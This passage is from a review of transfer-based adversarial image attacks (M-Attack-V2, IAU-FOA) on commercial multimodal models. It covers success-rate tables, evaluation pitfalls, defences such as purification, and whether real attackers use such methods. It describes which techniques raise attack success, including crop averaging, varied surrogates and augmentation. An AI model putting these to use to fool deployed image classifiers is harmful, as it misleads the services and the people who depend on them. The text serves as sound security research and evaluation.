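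The same paper introduces M-Attack-V2. The original attack used one crop per step, and the gradients from successive crops were almost unrelated even when the crops overlapped heavily. The new version averages over ten crops and adds two pictures similar to the target, so it aims at the general subject instead of one photograph. The table shows its success rates according to the judge.

| Model | ε = 16/255, 100 pairs | ε = 16/255, 1,000 pairs | ε = 8/255, 100 pairs | ε = 4/255, 100 pairs |
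|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 53% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 61% | 49% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 88% | 69% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 97% | 98% | 57% |

The attack succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which appears only in the first of these tests. These rates are high for an attack that gets no feedback from the victim. But when every keyword had to match, the success rates on the 1,000 pairs were 17% or 18% on the three GPT-6 models, 39% on Gemini and 51% on Grok.

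People had written keywords for only 100 of those 1,000 targets, so GPT-6 Astra wrote the rest. On the 100 targets that had both kinds, the two sets of keywords led to the same decision for 87% to 93% of images, depending on the rule, and the overall rates differed by at most 9 percentage points. This agreement is close enough to rank attacks, except those only a few points apart.

People can sometimes see a change of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues told participants to look for altered pictures, and the participants spotted 42% of those made with ε = 16/255 and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. With ε = 8/255, they spotted 27% and wrongly flagged 7%.

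### How repeatable the rates are

The paper gives two success rates for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna with ε = 16/255 and 100 pairs: 76% in the main comparison and 58% in the test of different limits. Samples of 100 images would rarely differ this much by chance. Some of the gap may arise because the services can answer the same question differently each time and the companies update them without notice. The 61% from 1,000 pairs is the most reliable of the three figures.

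Success rates from 100 pairs also tend to be too high. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 86.8% when the sample grew to 1,000 pairs, and M-Attack-V2's rate fell on all five models in the table above. A third team's attack, IAU-FOA, averaged 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs and 75.0% with 1,000. Jia, Qin and colleagues introduced it in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). It builds on their earlier attack, which matches parts of the two pictures as well as the whole, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025).

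Part of the drop for IAU-FOA may come from tuning, because Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by running 100-pair tests on those same six models and keeping the values that worked best. Their August 2026 test on five models not used in the tuning is a better guide for a new attacker.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
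| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

These figures use 1,000 pairs, ε = 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5, with GPT-4o as the judge. They can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' rates, which use a looser threshold of 0.3. M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o in 2025 differed by 25 points between the two thresholds.

### What raised success on commercial models

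Averaging over changes that may happen to the picture, an idea from laboratory attacks, also worked on deployed classifiers. IAU-FOA optimises over darker, brighter or tinted copies because a service may adjust images before classifying them. Without these copies, its average on the six models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

The second is a more varied set of surrogates. M-Attack-V2 normally uses four versions of CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues added a small multimodal model and DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions, success rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. MPCAttack, which also uses those two networks, reached only 48% and 38%, so the choice of surrogates doesn't fully explain M-Attack-V2's success.

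Ordinary image processing offered limited protection. When Jia and colleagues processed the pictures before giving them to the models, JPEG compression at 75% quality lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and DISCO, a trained image cleaner, lowered it to 58.7%. Purification with a diffusion model can protect far more. In tests on GPT-4o, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 72% of the time after light purification but only 7% after a strong version that nearly redrew the picture. Purification that strong would also remove detail from unaltered pictures.

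Visual reasoning did little to protect OpenAI's o3, an older model that can zoom in on parts of an image. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against it 98% of the time. Some of o3's answers mentioned that the middle of the picture looked odd but still described the target.

All of these tests used prompts that asked for a description. A business that uses a multimodal model as a classifier would more likely ask it to choose from a list, such as "cat", "lynx" or "bus". The published rates don't show whether that would make the attack easier or harder. It could be easier because a vague resemblance to a bus might be enough for the model to choose "bus", or harder if the model can still recognize the cat.

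### Do real attackers use these methods?

A common objection is that attackers have simpler options. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes an academic-industry study, led by Apruzzese, that found no real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detectors. It describes the most practical attack as simple blind changes, which need no queries or knowledge of the model.

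Reports of "real-world" cases also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published examples, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. All the tests described above likewise show only what an attacker could do.

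Attackers will probably use simpler methods than adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that a real attacker has to get past a whole system, not just its classifier, and does not have to keep changes invisible. Someone who only needs a service to return the label "bus" can upload a photograph of a bus. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds that adversarial examples are only one of the methods available to attackers.

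A common argument is that automation reduces the effort the harder methods require. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) argues that optimisers let an attacker produce adversarial examples automatically and on a large scale. The attacks certainly need little computing power. A light version of M-Attack-V2, with two crops per step, takes about 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. Both 2026 teams have released code or say they are releasing it, so an attacker no longer needs to understand a method to use it.

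Attackers can also search for adversarial inputs without computing gradients, as the Square Attack and the Boundary Attack do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose changes to a file in its main attack. To address the objection that attackers don't compute gradients, it also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is therefore weaker evidence that they don't search.

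Cheap tools probably matter most where a person and a classifier both look at the same picture. An attacker who wants a cat labeled as a bus can't simply upload a picture of a bus, because the person has to keep seeing a cat. Where no person looks, the objection seems right, and lower costs change little because uploading a bus is cheaper still. The lack of known cases fits this view but doesn't prove it, since a victim may never notice a successful attack. Network intrusion detection is also an unusually hard setting for the attacker, because outsiders normally can't query a detector, whereas anyone can buy queries from an image service.
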